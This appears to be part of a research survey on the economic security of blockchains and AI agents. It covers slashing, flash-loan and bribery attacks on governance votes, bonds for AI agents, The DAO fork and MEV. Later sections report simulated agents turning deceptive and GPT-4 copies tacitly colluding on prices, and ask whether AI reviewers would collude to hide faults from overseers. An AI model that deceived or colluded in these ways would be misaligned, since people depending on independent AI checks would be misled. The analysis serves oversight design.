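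Once attackers hold two-thirds of the stake, they can evade the penalty. Budish describes such an attacker as controlling the network's legal system, and concludes that deterrence then has to come from outside the network, for example from the law. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) notes that a validator may have lost its stake in one finalised version of the ledger but kept it in another. The penalty then takes effect only if people accept the version that contains it.

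Networks built on top of a proof-of-stake blockchain, such as rollups, don't automatically get the same protection. In *Accountable Safety for Rollups*, Tas, Adler and colleagues (2022) call a system accountable if, after a failure, it can prove that particular participants broke the rules without blaming an honest one. They found that existing rollups lacked this property because users could accept results based on data that the underlying blockchain later discarded.

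### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum has slashed very few validators. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases from the start of its proof-of-stake chain to 15 May 2023. In 230 of them, the validator had cast contradictory votes on blocks, and in the other 18, it had proposed two blocks for the same turn. 81 percent of the offences were detected within ten turns, or about two minutes.

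The count doesn't separate operators' mistakes from attacks, and the evidence for a penalty can't either. Someone who accidentally runs the same validator on two computers may produce the same pair of conflicting signatures as someone trying to cheat. It is therefore unclear how many of the 248 penalties, if any, punished an attacker.

Ethereum tries to treat mistakes leniently by making the penalty depend on how many validators offend together. According to *Is Ethereum Proof of Stake Sustainable?* (2023), each offender lost 1/32 of its deposit and, after 36 days, its place as a validator. The loss grew when the network penalised many validators at once. This is sensible because rewriting the ledger takes a large group, while a careless operator usually acts alone. But it deters individuals only weakly. A lone validator with a $100,000 deposit would lose about $3,125 plus future earnings,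 so a modest outside profit could make the offence worthwhile.

There may be few cases because the penalties deter attacks, or because few people ever wanted to attack. The count also includes only offences that leave signed proof. Slashing deters best when the evidence is this clear, and an AI agent's careless advice or misleading report rarely leaves comparable evidence. Group penalties could also punish AI agents wrongly. If thousands of them ran on the same model, one innocent fault could make them all fail together and look like a conspiracy.

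### Voting with other people's money

Deposits are supposed to make people who control a network lose money if they damage it. Token voting relies on a looser version of this idea, since large holders lose the most if the project fails. This failed at Beanstalk and Steem because the voters did not bear the risk of owning the tokens they voted with.

#### Beanstalk

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to be worth a dollar, gave votes to anyone who deposited certain assets. Its rules let voters carry out an emergency proposal after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this rule to pass a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which briefly provided around 80 percent of the votes. The attacker borrowed the money, voted,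 took the funds and repaid the loan in one transaction.

Many reports put Beanstalk's loss at $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) put it at about $77 million, excluding the project's own tokens. The attacker had almost nothing at stake in the vote, because a flash loan that can't be repaid is undone. Beanstalk also held no deposit that it could confiscate afterwards. It offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90 percent of the money (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

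Beanstalk did not require a delay between depositing assets and voting with them. Even a few minutes would have made a flash loan useless. The project's leaders acknowledged that they had not protected the vote count against such loans. A security firm had audited Beanstalk's contracts, but The Paypers reported that the audit came before the developers introduced the flaw.

Beanstalk responded by no longer letting votes take effect automatically. Token holders still vote, but five of nine keyholders must sign a proposal before it takes effect, and they can refuse if they believe a loan has distorted the result. This safeguard against borrowed votes depends on trusting the keyholders, all but one of whom are anonymous. In its *Disclosures*, Beanstalk DAO describes the arrangement as temporary and warns that nothing guarantees the keyholders will follow the vote. It also acknowledges that someone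 with enough capital could still buy a great deal of voting power.

#### Steem

Users of Steem, a social media blockchain, vote with locked-up tokens to elect the "witnesses" who produce its blocks. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that each user could vote for up to 30 witnesses, with each vote carrying the full weight of the user's tokens, and that the 20 most popular witnesses produced nearly all the blocks. A group with 60 percent of the votes cast could therefore fill all 20 places, rather than a proportional 12.

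In February 2020, many Steem users worried about the power of Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain company TRON. TRON and Steemit together owned many Steem tokens. On 24 February, Steem's witnesses changed the software so that those tokens could not vote. On 2 March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex added the votes of more than 42 million tokens to Sun's side, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Sun and the exchanges voted out all 20 leading witnesses and let the blocked tokens vote again.

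The exchanges were holding tokens for their customers, who had not asked them to vote. Steem's rules counted the tokens in an account regardless of who owned them. The customers also bore the main risks, since the exchanges had to lock up the tokens to vote and the dispute could have lowered the tokens' price.

Sun said the aim was to protect private property from "malicious hackers", meaning the witnesses who had blocked the tokens. His complaint had some merit, because the witnesses had stopped owners from voting with tokens they had acquired legitimately. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported that Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes within about a day. Binance's chief executive said the exchange would stand behind its users' decisions, according to ForkLog. The exchanges backed down because of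 public anger, and no penalty in Steem's voting rules had discouraged them from taking part.

### Bonds for AI agents

An AI agent could create the same problem by posting its customers' money as a bond, because the company that built it would lose nothing if the agent misbehaved. Recent proposals differ on who should pay and why the payment would improve the agent's behaviour.

| Proposal | Who stands to lose money | What triggers the loss | Why it should work |
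|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | The agent, which has an identified legal owner | An AI overseer finds malice or negligence | The agent or its owner wants to keep the bond |
| Chandra and colleagues | The company that deploys the agent | A finding of harm survives any challenge | The company wants to keep the bond and can influence the agent |
| Baxi | The agent, including for work it passes to other agents | The agent breaks a rule that a computer can check | The agent maximises its profit |
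| Ruan | The agent | Records of its actions show a violation | The agent can do less without money |

Tomašev and colleagues would also revoke an offending agent's credentials and freeze its assets. These measures take away the agent's means to do harm, so they can restrain an agent that no penalty would deter, but only after it has misbehaved.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) relies heavily on deterrence, proposing to slash an offending agent's deposit and suspend its payments. It cites a simulated economy in which 31 percent of AI agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth more than three times as fast as honest agents. If real agents behaved this way, a deposit would have to be large enough to cancel out those gains, but the simulation doesn't show whether the threat of losing it would deter them. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, whose token the plan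 would use.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a system in which each contract carries a fixed penalty, and the total penalties an agent can face at any time may not exceed a limit based on safety tests. An agent's worst test result sets its limit, so a good score in one area can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. The limit also falls over time unless the agent passes new tests. Baxi assumes that agents maximise profit, and offers a proof that such agents would invest in becoming more reliable under these rules.

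In Chandra and colleagues' plan, the agent has no money and the company that deploys it posts the bond, so they don't have to guess what the agent wants. The public could also judge how confident the company is from the size of the bond. Of these proposals, this one assumes the least about the agent, because it relies on the company caring about money, which companies generally do. But the company still has to be able to prevent the harm, by changing the agent's behaviour or not deploying it. The plan also needs a trusted body to decide whether harm occurred.

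### Harms larger than the bond

All of these bonds are capped, although the harm an agent causes may be unlimited. Chandra and colleagues explicitly cap a company's losses at the bond if it keeps its agent within approved limits, but make its liability unlimited if it doesn't. They include the cap because few companies would otherwise accept outside control over their agents.

The cap can discourage spending on safety. Suppose a company has posted a $1 million bond, and its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 million in harm. A repair that costs $50,000 a year would remove the risk. It would save the public an average of $200,000 a year, but the company only $10,000 in expected losses from the bond. A company that cared only about money would pay for the repair if it were liable for all the harm, but under the cap it would leave the fault in place, even if the trusted body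 always detected the harm.

The victims might also recover little, 5 cents per dollar of harm in this example. Chandra and colleagues would divide the bond only among people who had paid into the fund to stop the agent and then suffered proven harm. A victim who had supported the agent, or had never heard of the vote, would get nothing from the bond.

Baxi's limit has a similar gap because it caps the total penalties in an agent's contracts, which may be much smaller than the damage the agent can do. An agent with a $2,500 penalty for mishandling a payment could still send $1 million to the wrong account. Baxi restricts the system to tasks whose rules a computer can check, which should prevent some of these errors, but the proof of "bounded economic exposure" covers only the penalties.

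Larger bonds would help, and they are cheaper than Bitcoin's form of security because an honest participant eventually gets the money back. If the participant could otherwise earn 5 percent a year on that money, a $10 million bond would cost $500,000 a year in lost returns. But the cost doubles whenever the possible harm doubles, and careful developers without much capital might be unable to compete.

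Insurance could spread that burden. If 1,000 agents each had a 0.1 percent annual chance of causing a $1 million loss, their owners could cover the average cost by paying $1,000 each a year instead of each locking up $1 million. Tomašev and colleagues suggest premiums that depend on risk, which would give owners a continuing reason to make their agents safer. If careless owners paid the same premium as careful ones, insurance would weaken deterrence. Insurance could also fail when many agents share a model. If a single flaw caused 100 of them to incur losses at once, the total would be $100 million, while premiums would raise only $1 million a year.

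Another response is to hold owners responsible for damage beyond the bond. This relies on courts, which are absent from Budish's account of Bitcoin, and one legal system can cover any number of agents without a separate deposit for every possible harm. That is why Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a verified legal owner. But an owner may be bankrupt, or may stay pseudonymous if the market's identity checks fail. A company with $50 million also can't lose more than that, even if it causes a $10 billion disaster.

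Chandra and colleagues' plan doesn't cover catastrophes, which no payment can reverse. A bond might still deter a company from deploying an agent it can't control, but only if the company expected the agent to cause harm and stood to lose more than it would earn in the meantime.

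## Can collusion and bribery be prevented?

Designers usually set bonds and penalties to deter one participant at a time. Most incentive proofs likewise show only that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so two participants may still gain by changing their strategies together.

Suppose three reviewers judge a faulty piece of work, and each earns $10 for agreeing with the majority and loses $10 otherwise. A reviewer who alone approves the work loses $10 instead of earning $10. But if two approve it, they form the majority and earn $10 each, while the honest reviewer loses $10. A supplier who would make $1,000 from the approval could pay two reviewers $100 each to approve it and keep $800.

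Some groups need no briber at all, like the UMA voters who had bets on the questions they were settling.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how a briber can win a vote by promising bribes, without having to pay them. Buterin credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack targets systems that, like Kleros, pay voters for siding with the majority.

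Suppose 101 people vote on whether an event happened, and each earns $10 for matching the majority. The event did not happen, so if everyone expects honest votes, voting No pays. A briber promises $11 to each person who votes Yes, but only if No wins. In Buterin's notation, P is the normal reward of $10 and epsilon (ε) is the extra dollar.

| | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
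| No promise: you vote No | $10 | $0 |
| No promise: you vote Yes | $0 | $10 |
| With the promise: you vote No | $10 | $0 |
| With the promise: you vote Yes | $11 | $10 |

The promise makes voting Yes pay more however the others vote. Even a voter certain that the briber will fail should vote Yes, because the briber covers the loss. If everyone reasons this way, Yes wins unanimously, the briber owes nothing, and the system pays each of the 101 voters $10 for a false answer.

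The briber still needs money to back the promise. If Yes lost by 50 votes to 51, the briber would owe $550. Buterin's argument therefore assumes that voters believe the promise, and that most of them care only about the money. If 51 voters stay honest whatever anyone offers, the briber may pay up to $550 and get nothing. A victim with a lot to lose could also make a counteroffer, so the attack works best when the harm is spread over many people.

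Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory. When Buterin wrote, a miner earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the winning version of the ledger and nothing for one on a losing version. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins for each block on a fraudulent version, payable only if that version lost. For six blocks, the attacker would have to pledge about 150 bitcoins, far less than the cost of most of the world's mining machines. Buterin suggested that Bitcoin may have survived because attackers can't be sure that enough miners are selfish. If so, Bitcoin's security depends partly on miners' honesty, which the incentives were supposed to make unnecessary.

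One of the defences he considered was to make voters post a deposit, which the losing side forfeits when the result is close. If each voter deposited $1,000, the briber in the example would have to promise more than $1,010 per vote, and could owe over $50,000 instead of $550. The attack would still be free if it succeeded, but fewer people could credibly promise that much.

Another defence lets each round of voting decide who earned the rewards in the previous round. A briber would then have to corrupt all the later rounds too. But if voters expect the briber to buy a future round outright, they have a reason to cooperate with the briber in every round before it. Buterin thought a large deposit would give similar protection more simply.

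Voters could also try to take the briber's money. If 61 of them agreed to vote No and 40 to vote Yes, No, the true answer, would win and the group would collect $1,050 instead of the usual $1,010. But each of the 61 could earn another dollar by switching, and if enough of them did, Yes would win and the briber would pay nothing. Buterin hoped that someone might find a stable version of this plan, but warned designers to prepare for the possibility that nobody would. In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he described a general form of the problem, in which a system may resist attackers up to a certain size, but an attacker large enough to succeed pays nothing.

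### Why a voter might believe the briber

Ordinary bribes depend on trust, because no court will enforce them. A briber has little reason to pay after winning, and a voter has little reason to vote as agreed after being paid. Smart contracts remove much of this uncertainty by letting the briber lock the money in a program that anyone can read and that pays automatically if the blockchain's records meet the stated condition. *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a 2015 forum post about Buterin's essay, pointed out that this makes his strange promise possible in practice.

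Political elections use the secret ballot to make bribery harder, since a buyer can't check how a seller voted. Blockchain votes are often public. Some projects hide them, but only until voting closes, so a buyer can still check afterwards.

Binding promises can also change the outcome of an auction. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies sales of several identical items in which bidders can commit to a strategy in advance. It finds that one bidder could get an item for free while the others willingly entered a lottery for the rest, also for free, and that the seller would lose most of the revenue.

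Suppose ten bidders compete for eight items, and each bidder values an item at about $100. If one bidder takes an item and the other nine draw lots for the remaining seven, each of the nine has a 78 percent chance of getting one. That chance is worth about $78, so any of them who would otherwise have paid more than $22 prefers the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach's result requires that the items not be too scarce and that bidders value them similarly. It covers common kinds of auction and Ethereum's rule for pricing transactions.

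*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) argues that spreading power among many people can make bribery cheaper, even though the briber has to reach more of them. Budish had put the cost of bribing miners at no more than what they would expect to lose if the attack succeeded. Newman shows that the cost can be much lower, because a small miner's choice may barely affect whether the attack succeeds, and other people bear most of the damage.

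The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose 10,000 people each own $1,000 of a token, and a harmful proposal would cut its price by 20 percent, costing each of them $200. If each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, selling a vote costs its owner two cents on average. A buyer offering five cents per vote could get 6,000 votes for $300 and cause $2 million in losses.

### An open market in votes

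People now trade votes openly. Colebrander and Nave describe several services for this in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. One, Hidden Hand, has handled more than $35 million in payments to voters who decide how projects distribute new tokens. Another, LobbyFi, lets people lend out their voting power while they keep their tokens. It sells the combined votes one proposal at a time, at a fixed price or by auction.

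When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges 1 percent of the expected gain, so buying votes is worthwhile if it raises the buyer's chance of success by more than one percentage point. The market depends on the judgement of LobbyFi's staff, who can refuse to sell votes on a proposal they consider harmful and then vote against it by default.

#### The Arbitrum election

LobbyFi's best-known sale was in an election for Arbitrum's Oversight and Transparency Committee. The committee supervises OpCo, a company that works for Arbitrum's token holders, and approves its budgets and salaries. Twelve candidates stood for three seats, and voting ran from 27 March to 3 April 2025.

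CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reported that a buyer called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ether, or about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB, Arbitrum's token. The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 15 cents per $100 of tokens. In an earlier sale, 20.1 million votes cost less than $150.

The buyer supported Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he had not asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky". CryptoSlate estimated that a seat would pay nearly $100,000 over a year. For a candidate interested only in the pay, $10,000 would have been a good investment if it raised the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

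The purchased votes did not win Schiarizzi a seat, although CryptoSlate's article implied that they had. The results in Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* put him fourth with 26.31 million votes, 14.4 million behind the third-placed candidate. Without the purchased votes, he would have had about 7 million and come sixth, so they would have won him a seat if the committee had had a fourth one.

Most of the delegates (people who vote on behalf of other token holders) who replied in *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread about the purchase, opposed a ban. They thought a ban would hide the trade, whereas LobbyFi's openness had let them see who bought the votes. They suggested paying people to stake their tokens, encouraging more holders to vote, and limiting how many votes one voter could give a candidate. Another delegate warned that nobody can reliably judge a buyer's motives. A buyer might even support the weakest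 candidate to damage the committee.

In mid-2025, Arbitrum's token holders responded by removing the rule that candidates in the election could give themselves at most a third of their own votes. Arbitrum DAO's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO’s Procedures* explained that vote buying had made this limit impossible to enforce, because a candidate could send money to a new account and buy votes from there. The limit penalized only the candidates who obeyed it. In the committee's July 2026 election, one candidate reported in the comments on the election notice, *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)*, that they had given themselves half of their votes.

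#### Testing the defence

In late 2025 the security firm blockful bought votes for 1.4 ether in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the firm called the purchase a test and said it would resign if elected. Delegates who had not yet used all their votes pushed blockful out of the top six.

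Entropy, a company that helps run Arbitrum's governance, accused blockful of creating the risk it wanted to study, and argued that even a brief victory could have damaged confidence in the network. blockful replied that it had raised the problem months earlier and received little response. One seat would not have given blockful control, because the council has 12 members and acts only when nine agree. The test shows that delegates with votes in reserve can block a purchase they know about, but not how they would fare against a buyer who kept quiet.

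AGV, a gaming investment body overseen by Arbitrum's token holders, proposed another safeguard for its council elections. If purchased votes decided a seat, the winner would face a second vote. This would give token holders time to react, but only if they knew about the purchase. Someone could also buy votes in the second round.

Taking over Arbitrum would be much harder than winning a seat. Colebrander and Nave estimated that a buyer could get about 75 million votes by combining the vote-selling services with borrowed tokens. Passing a plainly harmful proposal would take about 200 million, because other voters would probably mobilise against it. The estimate doesn't include secret deals. Researchers have built working prototypes of hidden vote-buying groups, known as "dark DAOs". Colebrander and Nave found no sign of one at Arbitrum, but one would be hard to detect.

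Vote buying can also help people with a fair claim. In April 2022 a thief took $80 million from lending pools run by the project Tribe DAO. Its token holders voted to repay the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision. Two other projects, which had lost about $21 million between them, offered Tribe's voters more than $9 million to support repayment, and in September the voters approved it. The bribe was probably good for the victims as a whole, but it worked because the two projects could afford it. Victims with a valid claim and no money would have had to rely on the voters' sense of fairness.

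### Would AI systems collude?

A developer who uses AI systems to check one another can choose which systems take part, whereas an open blockchain has to accept anyone. The engineer K. Eric Drexler emphasizes this advantage in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that collusion is avoidable even among extremely capable systems, so people could safely use them to check each other's work.

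To deceive people together, AI systems would have to settle on the same false story and rely on each other to stick to it. Drexler thinks developers can make this difficult by giving the systems different roles and information, and no shared history in which to establish cooperation. Developers could also assign some systems to find faults in the others' answers. A system that tried to deceive people would then have to guess whether the others would cooperate, and a single honest report could expose it.

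The strength of this argument depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose five reviewers examine a dangerous plan, and each has an 80 percent chance of staying silent about it. If they decide independently, all five stay silent only 33 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model and always react the same way, they all stay silent 80 percent of the time, which is no better than using one reviewer.

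Critics doubt that separate AI systems will be this independent. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that agents built from the same model may converge on the same behaviour without communicating, much as Kleros jurors settle on the obvious answer. They recommend using models with different designs and training. That may not be enough, since Kota's AI judges came from different companies and still tended to make the same mistakes. But systems that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share an aim, and Drexler's proposal already calls for varied systems. The objection applies mainly to developers who don't vary their systems, perhaps because it is cheaper to run many copies of their best model.

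Reward rules also affect the incentive to collude. Two debaters compete for the same reward, so they would have a reason to collude only if they both wanted something that the reward didn't cover. Under mutual scoring, reviewers can have a reason to collude for the reward itself, because some agreements raise every reviewer's reward.

#### Price experiments

Markets offer some evidence of how AI systems can collude without an agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at the competitive price, or $15 if both charge more. A seller who undercuts the other earns $20 that day, but afterwards both go back to earning $10. If δ is the chance that trading continues for another day, keeping the price high is the better choice when

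15 / (1 − δ) > 20 + 10δ / (1 − δ),

or when δ is above 1/2. The sellers don't have to talk to each other, but they do have to expect to meet again.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested simple learning programs in a simulated market of this kind. Each program saw recent prices and adjusted its own to increase its profit. If a product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximized the two sellers' combined profit was about 1.92. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and typically gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that full cooperation would have brought. When one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while before both prices rose again.

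Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two copies of GPT-4 competed by setting prices for 300 rounds. They could see past prices and sales, and each kept written notes on its plans. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high they went. Prices were lower when the instructions included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales.

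These experiments support the critics' point that copies of a model can coordinate without an agreement. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because the researchers asked the models to make a profit and charging high prices was a good way to do it. A group of AI reviewers would need a comparable reason to hide a fault. Drexler's remedy also has some experimental support. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms differed.

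### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Governments have long experience of breaking up groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Idowu and colleagues sort governments' methods into five kinds and suggest a version of each for AI agents.

| Method | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Cut the agents' rewards, remove their tools or exclude them | It may be unclear which agent was responsible |
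| Leniency and whistleblowing | The truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing that cartel | Give immunity to the first agent to report, or pay agents to report others | Agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators check electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Keep full logs and audit some at random | Agents with similar training may act alike without colluding |
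| Market design | Sealed bids stop rivals from reacting to each other | Limit communication and repeated dealings, and mix different models | The same limits can prevent useful cooperation |
| Oversight bodies and procedures | Agencies rotate staff so that they don't grow close to the companies they regulate | Separate overseers from developers, and let people shut agents down | People can't review millions of dealings a day |

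Idowu and colleagues present these methods as ideas and did not test them together. They acknowledge that the methods can interfere with each other. For example, an agent that can't communicate freely may be unable to report a conspiracy.

Some evidence supports individual methods of preventing collusion. Chica and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, penalized simulated pricing programs that charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But to set such a penalty, a designer has to know what normal competition looks like, and Idowu and colleagues point out that nobody knows this yet for many new uses of AI.

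Another proposal they cite, by Banerjee (2023), resembles P + epsilon but uses the promise of payment to break up collusion. In the example with two sellers, a regulator could promise that whoever cut prices first would still earn $15 a day if the other retaliated. Undercutting would then always pay, so neither seller could count on the other to keep prices high. If the promise worked, the regulator would never have to pay. An overseer who can make believable promises therefore has some of the same power as a briber.

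Promises and penalties both depend on agents having a lasting identity. A developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. Tomašev and colleagues' requirement for a verified legal owner would help, because the copy would still belong to the same person or company. The requirement would deter collusion less if the owner profited from the collusion, as the owners of two colluding pricing agents would.

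## Do repairs hold?

Few mechanisms are right the first time, so it matters how well people can repair them after an attack. A repair may close one weakness and open another, or it may work only because people keep intervening. Two repairs on Ethereum are old enough that we can see their later effects. One reversed the 2016 theft from The DAO. The other is a series of attempts to limit the harm from MEV, the profit available to whoever chooses the order of transactions.

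### The DAO

The DAO, an investment fund, raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). An investor who wanted to leave could use a "split" function to move their share into a new fund called a child DAO. The developers had deliberately made leaving slow. The blog post *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) explains that nobody could withdraw directly and that the money had to stay in the child DAO for 27 days.

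On 17 June an attacker called the split function repeatedly before the first call had finished, and the fund paid out the same share each time. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker put the total at 3,641,694 ether, about a third of the fund and worth around $53 million. The writer thanked The DAO for the "reward" and argued that the code had offered it.

Hacking Distributed expressed some sympathy for this argument. The developers had never written a separate specification of what the fund should do, so there was nothing to check the code against. The theft still counts as exploiting a code flaw under the earlier categories, because the developers plainly meant to pay each share once, but that judgement depends on intentions they had not written down.

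The stolen ether had landed in a child DAO, so the delay applied to the thief too. Buterin (2016) told users the same day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days. The delay also trapped honest investors. Their child DAOs would run the same faulty code, and the attacker could follow them in and rob them there. A group of volunteers therefore used the attacker's method to move the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, into a child DAO they controlled.

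#### A freeze that would have backfired

Buterin's post also described a proposed freeze, under which miners would reject any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its children. Developers released the software for miners to activate on 30 June, but on 28 June Hacking Distributed (2016) pointed out a flaw. Ethereum charges for every step of a computation, even when the transaction fails, so that nobody can clog the network with pointless work for free. Under the freeze, miners could run a whole transaction before discovering that it touched the frozen money, and would then have to discard it without collecting a fee. Anyone could therefore keep miners busy for almost no money. The most likely attackers included people who had bet on a fall in the price of ether, another case of outside profit.

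Lange's *Security Alert* (2016) confirmed the problem for the Ethereum Foundation on the same day and suggested that the community vote against the freeze. A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that better programming would not help, because any attempt by most miners to block transactions based on what the transactions do would have the same weakness. Fortunately, the repair failed before it started, because outsiders had read the code within days of its release.

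#### The fork

The remaining option was to change the ledger. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that the community would have to choose. Hacking Distributed had already written that reversing the theft would suggest that smart contracts were no more binding than paper ones, while letting it stand would reward a thief.

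On 20 July, most of the network adopted software that moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' funds into a refund contract. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85 percent of miners were following the new version and that the contract had already returned about 4.5 million ether to investors. Other users refused the change and kept running the old ledger, where the theft was not reversed. That ledger became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The following week, *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) announced that the Ethereum Foundation was committing its resources to the new version.

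The fork did what its supporters wanted, but parts of the emergency lasted much longer than the 33 days between the theft and the fork. About 75,000 ether from unusual cases, such as overpayments, went unclaimed. According to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund*, six volunteers informally looked after the keys for nearly a decade, while the ether became far more valuable. In early 2026 they began turning the ether into a fund for Ethereum's security, with more formal management.

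The fork also didn't prevent other programmers from making the same mistake. Beyer's list of incidents from 2022 to 2026 still includes re-entry errors, the kind exploited in The DAO. The rewards and penalties in the rules played no part in the rescue. The delay gave people a month to argue and write software, and then they overrode the rules.

### The price of going first

MEV is a harder problem because nobody has to break into anything. Suppose a smart contract sells a token for $100, raising the price by 20 cents for each token bought and lowering it by 20 cents for each token sold. If Ana's order for 10 tokens goes first, the price climbs from $100 to $102 as she buys, and she pays $1,010 in total.

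But Ana's order is public while it waits, and a trader named Ben sees it. If Ben buys 10 tokens first, he pays the $1,010 and Ana pays $1,030. Ben then sells his tokens back for $1,030 and keeps $20, which is what Ana lost. He would pay almost $20 for the places just before and after Ana's order in the queue, and whoever orders the transactions can sell him those places or make the trades themselves.

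In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) gave this kind of profit its original name, "miner extractable value". They measured a narrow part of it, the profit from transactions that were certain to make money, such as one that buys a token for 2 ether and sells it for 3. For nine months they recorded the competing bids that automated traders, or bots, sent across Ethereum's network. Most of these bids would otherwise have been lost, because Ethereum's ledger keeps only the transactions that end up in a block.

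In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Two bots competed to take the offer, sending 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds, with each bot offering miners higher fees to go first. The winner made about $267 and paid a fee of about $5. The loser paid roughly $1.50 for a transaction that failed.

Sums like these totaled more than $6 million, which Daian and colleagues considered a low estimate because it covered only certain exchanges and the simplest trades. Across 138,948 such transactions, the typical bot kept 65 percent of the revenue after its estimated fees. The researchers' first report on the problem, published in August 2017, may have made it worse, since most of the profitable bots in their data appeared shortly afterwards.

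Daian and colleagues worried most that trading profits could make the ledger less secure. If a new block pays a miner $500 and a recent one contained $50,000 in trading profits, the miner may earn more by trying to replace the old block and take those profits. Analyses of Bitcoin's security had mostly ignored this incentive because the order of ordinary payments rarely matters. Smart contracts gave miners a source of income that the designers of the mining rewards had not accounted for.

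The first large repair came in 2021, when the research group Flashbots began running private auctions. Traders sent their transactions and bids directly to miners instead of bidding in public, so losing bids no longer had to take up space in blocks. This dealt with the congestion but did little for Ana, because Ben could still buy a place ahead of her, and the auction made it easier for him to do so.

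### Splitting the job in two

Private auctions also left a problem for the network. Finding the most profitable order of transactions takes skill and fast computers, so the validators who did it best would earn more and could gradually take over the network. Starting in September 2022, Ethereum responded by separating the job of building blocks from the job of proposing them.

Under this system, traders called searchers look for profitable sequences of transactions and send them to builders. Builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have them used. The validator whose turn it is, called the proposer, takes the highest bid without seeing the block's contents. If a block is worth 0.50 ether to a builder who wins with a bid of 0.45, the proposer gets 0.45 and the builder keeps 0.05. A go-between called a relay hides the contents until the proposer has signed, because otherwise the proposer could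 copy the trades and keep all the profit.

The split largely achieved its first aim. A small validator can now accept the same bids as a large one without knowing anything about trading. By December 2025, more than 92.5 percent of Ethereum's blocks came through this system, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But the builder market became far more concentrated. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20 percent of it. In September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7 percent.

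#### Why the builders merged into a few

Zhang and colleagues examined every Ethereum transaction from September 2023 to August 2025 and sorted them into 164,249 streams by the smart contract they went to. Only 75 streams went mainly to favoured builders, yet those 75 supplied about 71 percent of builders' trading revenue. A builder needs such streams to win auctions, but searchers prefer a builder who already wins often, because a trade that never gets into a block is worthless to them.

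The auction makes this worse. A builder who bids 0.001 ether too little earns nothing, so a small advantage can decide almost every block. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concentration is an inevitable result of separating the two jobs, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It rests partly on correlations between builders' market shares and their income from exclusive streams, and correlations can't establish which caused the other. For Titan and Beaverbuild, the two moved together while the firms were growing, but the correlation later weakened. One smaller builder won valuable exclusive streams and still did not grow, so those streams can't be the whole explanation.

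Binance's chain, which uses a similar split, offers some support. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that the largest builder there had 46.57 percent of the market, while seven of the nine builders together produced less than 13 percent of the blocks.

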